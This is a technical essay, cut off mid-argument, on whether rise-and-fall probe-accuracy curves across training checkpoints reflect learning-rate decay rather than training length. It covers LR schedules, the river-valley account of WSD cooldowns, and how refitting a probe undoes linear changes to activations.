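# Learning-rate decay as a cause of rise-and-fall probe curves during training

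## Learning-rate schedules and probe accuracy across checkpoints

Probing measures what information a neural network's activations carry. Researchers train a probe (a small, usually linear classifier) on those activations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Long training runs usually save checkpoints, or copies of the weights, at intervals, so researchers can train a probe on each checkpoint and plot probe accuracy over the course of training. Many of these curves rise and then flatten. Others peak well before the end of training and then decline, as Chiang, Huang and Lee found in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) for semantic roles (roughly, who did what to whom) in the language model ALBERT.

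In most training runs, the learning rate, which scales each weight update, rises briefly at the start and then falls, often for the rest of the run. Late checkpoints therefore differ from early ones in two ways. They have been trained on more data, and they come from a stage when the updates were much smaller. Either difference, or both, could lower a probe's score. A single run therefore can't show whether a rise-and-fall curve comes from longer training, which may have removed or buried information the network had, from the falling learning rate, or from both.

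### How a probe curve is made

To get one point on the curve, a researcher loads a checkpoint, freezes its weights, runs a set of labelled inputs through it and records the activations at some layer. She then fits a fresh probe to part of those recordings and scores it on the rest. For the next point she loads the next checkpoint and starts again with a new probe. If $h_\ell(x;\theta_t)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, in the checkpoint with weights $\theta_t$, then a linear probe predicts the label

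$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \left( w_k \cdot h_\ell(x;\theta_t) + b_k \right),$$

and the height of the curve at step $t$ is the share of held-out inputs for which $\hat y$ is correct. Fitting the probe changes only the $w_k$ and $b_k$. "Decodability" is a convenient name for the result: how well a stated kind of probe predicts a property from a stated layer, on data that played no part in fitting it.

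A recent example is the probe in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a nine-way logistic regression. The experimenters inject one of nine sentences into the activations of OLMo 3, an open language model, and the probe has to identify the sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Five-fold cross-validation, grouped by passage, keeps material from any one passage out of both halves of a split. The injection point, its strength and the layer that the probe reads stay fixed across seven pretraining checkpoints and the released model, which is what makes the points comparable. (The experimenters did choose the injection settings for the released model's best performance, which might tilt the comparison a little in its favour.)

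*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) also uses the same probe settings at every checkpoint. Each probe is a single linear unit on activations averaged over the sequence, trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. This rate is separate from the network's learning rate, which is the one at issue here.

A probe curve is hard to interpret when settings change between checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) includes an analysis of Pythia-1.4B, from a family of models released with their training checkpoints, in which the probe's layer was chosen separately at each checkpoint. A difference in probe accuracy between two of those checkpoints could come from the network or from the change of layer.

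The Pythia analysis also illustrates that a high probe score implies little about the model's behaviour, because a linear probe can often recover an answer that the model does not give. In some trials, the model answered wrongly and gave the right one of six candidates less than a one-in-six probability, but the probe still picked it. The number of these trials grew from 64 to 147 over training.

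A low or falling score is even harder to interpret. The information may be gone from the layer, it may remain in a form that a linear rule misses, or a different layer may now carry it. The choice of probe also affects the curve. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of the language model RoBERTa, reports a pilot in which small multi-layer classifiers produced curves that did not track the network's learning at all. The choice of measure can even reverse the trend. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), accuracy at predicting a word's dictionary form is lower in the finished OLMo-2-7B than in its early checkpoints, while selectivity, which compares the real task with a control task, rises throughout training. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) cautions that, in fine-tuned models, better or worse encoding of linguistic knowledge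 cannot explain every change in probe accuracy.

Probe curves are still useful. A fall in decodability reflects both the network and the probe, and it needs an explanation. But when the learning rate decays during training, its effect is hard to separate from that of training length, which is the explanation people usually consider first.

### The learning rate and its schedules

In the simplest form of training, stochastic gradient descent, each step subtracts from the weights the gradient $g_t$ of the loss, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_t$:

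$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t .$$

Most large language models train with AdamW, a refinement that rescales the gradient for each weight separately. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its update in a form equivalent to

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights toward zero (a different thing from the decay of the learning rate, despite the name). The learning rate multiplies both terms, so cutting it tenfold cuts the shrinkage tenfold along with the step.

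A schedule is a rule that fixes $\eta_t$ for every step. Nearly all of them start with a warmup of $W$ steps, in which the rate climbs in a straight line to its peak: $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\, t/W$. For what comes afterwards, let $p = (t-W)/(T-W)$ be the fraction of the remaining run that is complete, with $T$ the planned total number of steps and $\eta_{\min}$ the floor at which the rate ends up. The common choices are:

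- constant: $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}$
- linear: $\eta_t = \eta_{\max} - (\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,p$
- cosine: $\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})(1+\cos \pi p)$
- warmup-stable-decay (WSD): $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}$ up to some step $D$, and then $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\, f(t)$, where $f$ falls from 1 to zero or to a low floor by the end

Cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate was the usual schedule for years. Bergsma and colleagues list GPT-3, Chinchilla, the first two Llama generations and Pythia among the models that used it, though they got better results with linear decay to zero in their own experiments.

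With that 10% floor, the cosine formula becomes

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}} = 0.1 + 0.45\,(1+\cos\pi p).$$

At the midpoint the cosine is zero and the rate is 55% of its peak. At three quarters the cosine is about $-0.707$, which gives $0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.293$, or about 23%. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through the run, the rate drops from 87% of peak to 23%, about 70% of the total decline. A probe score that starts to fall around halfway through a cosine run does so when the rate is falling fastest.

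Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule in *MiniCPM*, a report on a family of small language models. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that several other groups studied much the same idea independently. After warmup, the schedule holds the learning rate constant and high for most of the run, then lowers it in a short final phase, the cooldown. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a model with 36 million parameters, the loss fell slowly during the constant phase and then sharply during the cooldown, ending at or below that of a cosine run of the same length. A cooldown lasting 10% of the training tokens gave the full benefit, but 2.5% was too short. Wen and colleagues explain the sharp drop as progress that the high rate hides until the decay.

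The shape of the cooldown varies. One popular version, described in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), multiplies the peak rate by $1-\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the completed fraction of the cooldown, so the rate falls to half its peak in the first quarter of the cooldown.

The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak under four schedules, leaving out the warmup.

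| Share of run completed | Constant | Linear to zero | Cosine to 10% | WSD, last 10% linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 75 | 87 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 23 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 | 11 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Two checkpoints taken three quarters of the way through training can come from runs whose updates differ in size by a factor of four.

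### A mid-run checkpoint and a finished short run

If a network is trained for $T$ steps on a cosine schedule that decays to 10% of the peak learning rate, its checkpoint at $T/2$ doesn't show what the network would have been like on half the budget. The learning rate at that checkpoint is still 55% of peak, whereas a run planned for $T/2$ steps would have reached 10%. The long run has also averaged about 84% of the peak rate up to that point, compared with 55% for a complete short run. The two networks therefore differ even if they processed identical data in the same order.

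Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly in *Anytime Pretraining*. They trained language models with 150 million and 300 million parameters at a series of budgets, each double the last. The smallest budget was about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling study made standard. The largest was 32 times that for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. For each budget, they trained separate cosine runs that ended at that budget, tuned the peak learning rate and one other optimizer setting, and kept the best validation loss. They call the curve through these best losses the cosine envelope. It shows the loss one can reach at each budget if one knows the budget in advance. They then evaluated intermediate checkpoints from cosine runs tuned for a long budget. At both model sizes, these checkpoints had substantially higher loss than the envelope.

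Hu and colleagues had found the same thing. They trained their 36-million-parameter model for 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, using cosine learning-rate schedules of various lengths. In each case, the loss was lowest when the schedule's length matched the training budget.

A second result from Meterez and colleagues suggests that the long run's intermediate checkpoints fell short probably because the cosine schedule was unfinished, rather than because they needed more data. They also trained models at a constant learning rate and, instead of decaying it, evaluated a running average of the weights. With settings chosen at four times the Chinchilla budget, a single run of this kind at 150 million parameters stayed within 0.0051 of the envelope's loss at every later budget they checked. The data already processed at an intermediate point was therefore enough to produce a network nearly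 as good as the envelope's.

These results are for validation loss in fairly small models trained without weight decay. They show that the mid-run checkpoint and the finished short run differ enough to have different losses, so we can't assume that a probe would score the same on both. They do not show that the probe's scores would differ, or in which direction.

WSD can avoid this problem because a laboratory can keep one run going at a constant rate (the trunk), copy its weights at any step, and cool the copy down separately (a branch) while the trunk continues. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a set of Japanese language models, gives this reason for preferring WSD to a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate has already partly decayed at intermediate checkpoints. The first phase of training for its 8-billion-parameter model lasted 3,000,000 steps, with a warmup over the first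 2,000, a constant rate after that, and a cooldown over the last 100,000. Finished branches from the same trunk share their warmup and constant phase, so they differ mainly in how long the trunk ran before the cooldown.

Even then the match is imperfect. The best constant learning rate seems to depend on the planned length of training, as Bergsma and colleagues and the *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) both note. A rate that suits a long trunk run may therefore suit its early branches less well.

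### Why one run cannot separate the two

Under a smoothly decaying schedule, no two steps after the warmup have the same learning rate. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more of the same data does not help distinguish them.

A toy calculation makes this concrete. Let $x$ be the fraction of the run completed and $r$ the learning rate as a fraction of its peak, and suppose, to make things as easy as possible, that probe accuracy depends on each in a straight line:

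$$A = a + b\,x + c\,r .$$

Here $b$ is the effect of training length and $c$ the effect of the learning rate. If the rate decays linearly to zero, then $r = 1-x$, and

$$A = (a+c) + (b-c)\,x .$$

The curve determines the difference $b-c$ but not $b$ or $c$ separately. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% at the midpoint to 76% at the end, so that $b-c=-8$ points per full run. Longer training might lower accuracy by 8 points while the learning rate has no effect ($b=-8$, $c=0$), or decay might account for the full 8-point drop ($b=0$, $c=8$). Longer training might also *raise* accuracy by 8 points while decay lowers it by 16 ($b=8$, $c=16$), in which case the usual reading of the curve has the wrong sign for the effect of training length. All three cases give the same curve at every checkpoint.

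Saving checkpoints more often only adds points to that curve. Repeating the run with other random seeds shows how noisy the curve is, but every repetition pairs the same steps with the same rates. A cosine schedule separates the effects of time and learning rate only if we assume that both are linear. Its rate is not a linear function of time, so under that assumption a regression would return separate values for $b$ and $c$. Without the assumption, any pattern attributed to the rate could equally be attributed to time. The warmup passes through the same rates as the later decay, but the network is barely trained at that point, so the comparison is poor.

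Most learning happens early in training, which makes the problem worse. According to *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), a study of how linguistic information develops during training, most tasks come close to 90% of their final probe performance within 10,000 to 100,000 steps. If the rise ends that early, almost any later change in the curve during a long run with a smooth decay coincides with a falling learning rate. This does not mean that decay lowers every score. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), probes of RoBERTa checkpoints level off early on syntactic tasks but keep improving on semantic ones.

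A WSD run is more informative because training continues at a fixed learning rate during the constant phase. If a probe score declines during that phase, a falling learning rate cannot be the cause. This does not by itself prove that the length of training is the cause, because other things can change in the same phase. The LLM-jp-4 project switched to a new mix of training text after about 6.3 trillion tokens and, for its 8-billion-parameter model, quadrupled the batch size at the same time. The last point on a curve is also often a released model that has been through extra stages. OLMo 3's released base model, for example, went through a further round of mid-training and long-context training.

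### Schedule artifacts

A schedule artifact is a rise or fall that someone has attributed to training length but that disappears when one compares checkpoints at the same phase of the schedule. This comparison is a schedule-matched control. The checkpoints it compares trained for different lengths of time but had the same learning-rate treatment. They might be two points on a constant-rate trunk, or two branches that went through the same kind of cooldown. If a score falls along a cosine run, but an early and a late branch score similarly after cooldown, the fall was a schedule artifact. If the late branch still scores lower, training length, or something that changed with it such as the data, remains a serious candidate for the cause.

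Calling the fall in probe accuracy an "artifact" means that it has been attributed to the wrong cause, not that it was measured wrongly. Learning-rate decay does change the network, so if a probe scores 80% before the cooldown and 76% after it, both scores may well be correct. People usually download and use the cooled network, and the lower score is the relevant one for what a linear probe can extract from it.

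It is a mistake to infer that the network would have kept the property if training had stopped sooner. A laboratory that acted on this inference would plan a shorter run with its own learning-rate decay. If decay caused the probe's score to fall in the original run, the score would fall in the shorter run too.

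## The river-valley account of progress hidden until decay

The loss drops sharply during a WSD cooldown but not in a trunk that continues at the constant learning rate over the same stretch, so extra data can't explain the drop. Wen and colleagues explain it by treating the loss as height above a map whose coordinates are the network's weights. In their account, training happens in a deep valley with a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream quickly, but it also keeps knocking them up the steep hillsides, so the loss stays high. When the rate falls, the weights settle toward the river, and the progress they had already made downstream appears in the loss.

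If this is right, the loss at a checkpoint combines the effects of distance travelled downstream and height above the river. The distance depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far, and the height depends mostly on the learning rate at that checkpoint.

### The river and the hillsides

The definition of the river uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each of them. Wen and colleagues define a river as a one-dimensional curve $\mathcal M$ on which the gradient always lies along the flattest direction:

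$$\nabla L(w) \parallel v_d\big(\nabla^2 L(w)\big) \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal M .$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $v_d$ is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. At a point on the river, the loss slopes only downstream. All directions perpendicular to the river are "mountain" directions.

A few more assumptions must hold for this curve to run through a valley. The loss has to curve much more sharply in every mountain direction than it does along the river, and the river has to turn slowly. Near the river, the gradient stays within fixed bounds and never reaches zero, so moving downstream can always lower the loss further. The loss is smooth with bounded curvature, and weights that start in the valley stay there long enough to reach the river.

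Wen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with no noise in the gradient, gradient descent started on the river stays close to it. After $k$ steps at rate $\eta$, the weights have moved about as far as a point sliding smoothly along the riverbed would in time $\eta k$. Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the progress in a given number of steps.

### What the theorems claim

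Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, so every step contains some noise. To handle this noise, Wen and colleagues need stronger assumptions. They now assume that the river is a straight line and that the noise is Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each mountain direction and none along the river. They also assume that the curvature of the hillsides barely changes from place to place, that the learning rate is small, and that the optimizer is plain stochastic gradient descent, not AdamW.

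Theorem 3.4 covers the constant phase. Once the weights have had time to spread out across the valley, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[L(w_k)] \approx L\big(x(T_0+\eta k)\big) + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $x(T)$ is the point that a smooth slide along the river reaches at time $T$, and $T_0$ is an offset that depends on the starting point. The first term is the river part of the loss. The second is the hill part, the average cost of being up on the hillsides, and it is proportional to the learning rate.

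Theorem 3.5 covers a decay phase up to a tenth as long as the constant phase before it. It applies to one particular schedule, in which the rate at step $k$ is

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta}{2+(k-k_s)\,\eta\gamma},$$

with $k_s$ the step at which decay starts and $\gamma$ a lower limit on the curvature of the hillsides. This schedule begins at half the constant rate. The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss:

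$$\mathbb E[L(w_k)] \lesssim L\Big(x\big(T_0+\textstyle\sum_{i\le k}\eta_i\big)\Big) + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta_k\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The bound on the hill part now shrinks in proportion to the current learning rate. The river part also keeps improving, but by less with each step.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that curved rivers, and rivers of more than one dimension, behave similarly. For the curved case, they give a two-dimensional simulation with a sine-shaped valley floor, but no proof.

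### Deriving the hill part in two dimensions

A valley with only two weights is enough to see where both parts come from. Let

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\gamma x^2 - s\,y .$$

The river is the line $x=0$. Along it the loss falls by $s$ for each unit of $y$, and $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the hillsides. With noise $\xi_k$ of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in the $x$ direction only, the updates are

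$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)\,x_k + \eta\,\xi_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta\,s .$$

Under the second update, steps with rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$ move the weight $y$ by $s\sum\eta_i$, which lowers the river loss by $s^2\sum\eta_i$.

In the $x$ direction, each step shrinks the distance to the river by a factor of $1-\eta\gamma$ and then adds a random kick. At a constant rate, the shrinking and the kicks come into balance, and the variance $V$ of $x$ stops changing. It then satisfies

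$$V = (1-\eta\gamma)^2\,V + \eta^2\sigma^2 ,$$

which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(2-\eta\gamma)} .$$

The expected hill loss is $\tfrac12\gamma V$, or

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta\gamma)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4} \quad\text{when } \eta\gamma \text{ is small.}$$

This is half the constant in Theorem 3.4. Wen and colleagues give $\eta\sigma^2/2$ per mountain direction in both the ICLR 2025 version and the longer preprint. But a lemma on the quadratic case in the preprint's appendix gives exactly the variance derived here, which implies $\eta\sigma^2/4$. For a constant learning rate, $\eta\sigma^2/4$ seems to be correct.

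The factor of one half in the hill loss is correct for the decay phase. Choosing each rate to minimize the next variance, by setting the derivative of $(1-\eta\gamma)^2V+\eta^2\sigma^2$ with respect to $\eta$ to zero, gives the schedule of Theorem 3.5, up to a one-step difference in indexing. The hill loss after each step is then exactly $\eta_k\sigma^2/2$. The first rate in that schedule is $\eta/2$, so the hill loss there is $\eta\sigma^2/4$, the same to first order as at the end of the constant phase. Using one half for the constant phase too would double the hill loss in a worked example, but it doesn't affect the argument, since the hill loss is proportional to the learning rate with either factor.

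The approximate hill loss $\eta\sigma^2/4$ does not depend on the steepness $\gamma$. On a steeper hillside the weights stay closer to the river, but each unit of distance adds more loss, and the two effects cancel. Steepness does affect how long the weights take to settle after the learning rate changes. The gap between the current variance and its new resting value is multiplied by $(1-\eta\gamma)^2$ at each step, so the weights settle faster in steeper directions.

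### A worked example

Take $\gamma=10$, $\sigma=10$ and $s=0.01$, which are invented numbers that make the river very gentle compared with the hillsides. At a rate of $\eta=0.02$, each step lowers the river loss by $\eta s^2 = 0.000002$, and 100,000 steps lower it by 0.2. The hill loss throughout is

$$\frac{0.02\times 100}{2\,(2-0.2)} \approx 0.56 .$$

Cutting the rate to 0.002 lowers the resting value of the hill loss to $0.2/(2\times1.98)$, or about 0.05. The weights get 99% of the way there in about 115 steps, so these steps reduce the loss by more than twice as much as the previous 100,000 did. They contribute only about 0.00002 to progress downstream.

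The table compares three schedules, measuring loss from the height of the river at the start.

| Schedule | River part | Hill part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 for 100,000 steps | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 for 100,000 steps | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 for 100,000 steps, then 0.002 for 500 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

At step 100,000, the run with the low learning rate looks much better than the run with the high one, although it has gone only a tenth as far downstream. After 500 more steps, the high-rate run looks better.

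With the same numbers, it is easy to misread a comparison of checkpoints. Suppose a researcher cools a branch at the start of this stretch of trunk and gets a loss of 0.05, then evaluates the uncooled trunk 100,000 steps later and gets 0.36. If she attributed the difference to training length, she would conclude that longer training had made the model worse, even though it had moved steadily downstream the whole time. The uncooled trunk would need about 250,000 steps to match the early branch's loss. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, count WSD's reliance on explicit decay phases to track progress among its drawbacks.

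Under a cosine schedule, the river loss and the hill loss fall at the same time, and the share of the improvement due to the schedule depends on the length of the run. If the rate falls from 0.02 to 0.002 along a cosine over 100,000 steps, it averages 55% of its peak, so the river loss falls by 0.11. The hill loss, which falls because of the schedule, drops by about 0.5, more than 80% of the total improvement. In a run ten times as long, the river loss would fall by 1.1 and the hill loss still by about 0.5, so the hill's share would be roughly 30%.

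### Interpolating between GPT-2 checkpoints

To look for the valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They kept the learning rate constant for 25 billion tokens and saved the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion. From the 20-billion checkpoint, they also started a branch whose learning rate decayed over the next 5 billion tokens. They then evaluated the loss at points on the straight line between two sets of weights,

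$$W(t) = t\,W_0 + (1-t)\,W_1, \qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The loss dipped midway between the two constant-rate checkpoints, so a blend of the two models did better than either. Across blends of the checkpoints from the start and end of the decay, the loss fell smoothly toward the later one.

The two-dimensional valley gives the same result. Two checkpoints far apart on the trunk have independent positions on the hillsides, each with variance $V$, so the expected hill loss of a blend is

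$$\tfrac12\gamma V\,\big(t^2+(1-t)^2\big),$$

which at the midpoint is half its value at either end. Blending cancels part of the bouncing. The running weight averages that Meterez and colleagues used in place of decay probably work for this reason. After a decay, one end of the line is already close to the river, so the loss simply descends toward it.

This is good evidence for the hillsides but weaker evidence for the river. In an ordinary bowl with noisy updates and no river, two points scattered around the bottom would still have a dip between them, and a line from a scattered point to the bottom would still slope smoothly down. The dip in the GPT-2 run shows that the constant-rate checkpoints sit above a lower region, but not that this region slopes steadily downhill in some flat direction.

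A better test of the river account is whether decayed models improve as the high-rate phase gets longer, and whether the progress survives when the rate goes back up. According to Theorem 3.5, the weights keep moving along the river during decay, so training should be able to continue from a decayed checkpoint. Wen and colleagues therefore tried a variant, WSD-S, that returns to the high rate directly from that checkpoint. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and decayed the rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. At each point, the single run came within 0.006 of the loss of a separate cosine run with the same budget. With equal total compute, WSD-S also beat standard WSD at every model size by the end of training, though it did worse at an intermediate point for the smallest model.

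Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits the two-part formula less well. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens with either WSD-S or a cosine schedule, then for another 50 billion with either one. The models that started with WSD-S finished with lower loss, whichever schedule followed. But Wen and colleagues also note that the two schedules can produce similar loss in a single run. The formula puts two models with the same loss and current learning rate at the same point along the river, so they should continue equally well. Wen and colleagues suggest that a long time at a low rate harms the model in a way that doesn't show up in the loss. Whatever the cause, the network's state seems to depend on more of the learning rate's history than its sum and current value.

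### A toy language of cities and names

Wen and colleagues propose that a language model's loss has this river-valley shape because some tokens are more predictable than others. Some next tokens are nearly certain, such as the end of a well-known fact, while others are open, such as whatever follows "I am". Large steps help with near-certain tokens, because the model can keep raising its confidence, but they overshoot on open ones, where the model has to match a set of probabilities.

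They make the idea precise with an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The model is a table of scores, one for each pair of city and name, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. If $P_{i,j}$ is the true probability of name $j$ in city $i$, then at the best possible scores the curvatures of that city's loss add up to

$$U_i = \sum_j P_{i,j}\,(1-P_{i,j}) = 1-\sum_j P_{i,j}^2 .$$

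A city where 90% of residents are called Ken and 10% are called Bob has a total curvature of $1-0.9^2-0.1^2=0.18$. A city with three names at 30%, 40% and 30% has a total curvature of 0.66. The city whose names are harder to predict forms steeper hillsides, while a city where nearly everyone has the same name is almost flat and behaves like the river.

Training this model on 1,800 near-certain and 1,800 uncertain cities, with ten possible names, reproduced the loss curve of a WSD run. Wen and colleagues then wrote the data as sentences and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decaying run had lower loss overall, and its advantage tended to be larger for cities with more uncertain names (rank correlation 0.388). The constant-rate run did slightly better on the near-certain cities.

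A correlation of 0.388 is moderate and leaves most of the variation between cities unexplained. The result for the near-certain cities is more useful here. It follows from the theory, because a run whose rate decays covers less distance downstream than one that stays at the high rate for the same number of steps. It also means a cooldown can lower the average loss while leaving the model worse on one kind of content than it would have been without the cooldown.

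### Bias and variance across cooldown shapes

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied the cooldown on its own in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a 210-million-parameter language model for 26,400 steps, then trained copies of it for another 6,600 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero along differently shaped curves. The popular "sqrt" shape, $1-\sqrt q$, where $q$ is again the completed fraction of the cooldown, drops early, while the "square" shape, $1-q^2$, stays high until late. Lowered linear shapes cut the rate at once, for example to 70% of its peak, and then decline in a straight line.

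For each shape, they trained nine models on the same data in different orders. They also averaged the weights of the nine, and compared everything with a reference model $m^*$, itself an average of models cooled for much longer. If $m_i$ is the model from the $i$-th order and $\bar m$ is the average model, then

$$\mathbb E[L(m_i)] - L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E[L(m_i)]-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

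Variance is the loss that averaging removes, and bias is the loss that remains. Decay shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias and higher variance than shapes that dropped it early. The sqrt and lowered linear (70%) shapes balanced bias and variance best, and they performed nearly the same.

In the two-dimensional valley, this split is the same as the split between river and hill. Averaging many runs brings $x$ back to the river, so the variance is the hill loss. The rest is the distance along the river to the reference model, which depends on the summed learning rate. The sums also account for the near-tie between the two best shapes, sqrt and lowered linear at 70%. As a fraction of the peak rate times the length of the cooldown, the sum is 0.33 for sqrt and 0.35 for lowered linear, compared with 0.67 for square.

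The agreement with Theorem 3.5 is only partial. If the hill loss depended only on the final learning rate, it would be zero for every shape, since every cooldown ended at zero. Dremov and colleagues still found variance, and it differed by shape, probably because the cooldown ended before the weights had settled in the flatter mountain directions. With the numbers from the worked example, even the best possible schedule of 6,600 steps leaves a hill loss of about 0.07, down from 0.5, in a direction with $\gamma=0.1$, and less than 0.001 in a direction with $\gamma=10$. Two checkpoints with the same current learning rate can therefore sit at different heights above the river if their rates fell along different curves.

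Dremov and colleagues also cooled the same model four times on separate portions of data and averaged the resulting models. The averages beat the individual models, with the largest gains for high-variance cooldown shapes, but none matched one longer run on all the data. This fits the river-valley account well, because averaging can bring the weights down to the river but can't move them along it. However, Dremov and colleagues suggest that the averaged models may simply have been undertrained.

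They also found that at the start of the cooldown, each new gradient tended to point against the running average of recent gradients, as expected if the weights were bouncing from one hillside to the other. By the end, the two were slightly aligned.

They also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of weight space. One axis ran from the start of the cooldown to its end, and the other followed ten ordinary optimizer steps. The plots show a valley along the first axis early in the cooldown, but only a basin by the end. Dremov and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the river valley. It is at least suggestive, but two directions chosen from the training path itself give limited information about a space with 210 million dimensions.

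### The same pattern in an image classifier

Wen and colleagues trace the valley to the uncertainty of next tokens. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) looked for it in an image classifier, which does not predict tokens. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model and a small convolutional network of about 334,000 parameters that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. Both used AdamW and a WSD schedule, but the image network needed a longer cooldown to match a cosine schedule.

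As in the earlier interpolations, the loss in both networks dipped between two checkpoints from the late constant phase and fell steadily from the start of the cooldown to its end. The valley shape therefore can't depend on anything specific to language. The explanation from uncertain tokens could still hold, since some images are also harder to label than others, but the experiments don't test whether that difference shapes the image network's valley.

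Belloni and colleagues then used weights from the last fifth of the constant phase and the first fifth of the cooldown to find the main direction of movement in each. They multiplied each direction by the Hessian to measure how sharply the loss curves along it. In both networks, the loss curved more sharply along the early cooldown direction, as expected if the weights stop drifting along the river and start moving down the hillside.

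This may be compatible with the slices that Dremov and colleagues plotted, even though the cooldown path there runs along the valley rather than down its side. Belloni and colleagues compared the cooldown with the net drift of the constant phase, whereas Dremov and colleagues compared it with a few individual optimizer steps. The cooldown path may well be steeper than the drift and flatter than the steps. A real network has many directions of intermediate curvature, which the picture of one river between two banks leaves out.

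The two-dimensional valley also oversimplifies the hillsides by keeping $\gamma$ constant, so the curvature is the same before and after the cooldown. Belloni and colleagues found that sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, tends to rise as the learning rate falls. The cooled weights end up in a part of the landscape with a different shape, and the straight-river theorems don't describe that change.

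There is also a rival explanation that needs no river. Schaipp and colleagues observed in 2025 that the loss curve of a language model under WSD looks very much like a theoretical bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex problems (roughly, problems whose loss surface is a single bowl). Neural networks aren't convex, so the match was surprising. Belloni and colleagues checked whether the surface is nearly convex along the path that training takes. For weights $x_i$ on the path and final weights $x^*$, they computed

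$$\tau_i = \frac{-\nabla L(x_i)\cdot(x^*-x_i)}{L(x_i)-L(x^*)} ,$$

which is positive when the downhill direction points at least partly toward the final weights. It was positive in nearly every case for both networks, and AdamW's updates pointed broadly the same way as plain gradient steps. Both findings make the convex explanation more plausible.

The two explanations differ on the geometry, but in both, the learning rate affects the loss separately from the amount of training. For probe curves, this effect matters more than whether the river-valley picture is right, because checkpoints from before and after learning-rate decay would not be comparable even if convex theory were the better account.

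### From loss to probes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns loss rather than decodability. The one partial exception is an experiment in an appendix by Dremov and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps during the cooldown, they fitted a linear layer to the activations of each network layer and scored it on held-out text. The scores improved throughout the cooldown, with the largest relative gains in the final layers, but they write that they did not reach useful conclusions from it.

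Their linear layers predicted the next token, which is the network's training task, so it is not very surprising that they improved as the loss fell. A probe for part of speech or semantic roles isn't directly tied to the training objective, so its score could rise or fall as the weights come down from the hillsides.

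## How the learning rate could change a probe's accuracy

A lower loss after a cooldown doesn't imply a higher probe score. The loss depends on how the network's later layers process the activations, and at any one checkpoint those layers have fixed weights. If a random change to the weights rotates the activations, the later layers no longer process them correctly and the loss rises. But the researcher fits a new probe at every checkpoint, and the new probe can adapt to the rotation.

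The hill part of the loss may therefore not appear in a probe curve. The learning rate can change a probe's accuracy only if it alters the activations in a way that refitting the probe cannot undo. It might do so by distorting features nonlinearly, by rescaling the activations when the probe is sensitive to scale, by favouring some patterns over others, or by making the network discard or move information.

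### What refitting can undo

Suppose that between two checkpoints the activation vector changes from $h$ to $Mh$ for every input, where $M$ is an invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can reverse). If a probe with weights $w_k$ worked on the old activations, then a probe with weights $w_k' = (M^{-1})^\top w_k$ works equally well on the new ones, because

$$w_k' \cdot Mh = w_k \cdot h .$$

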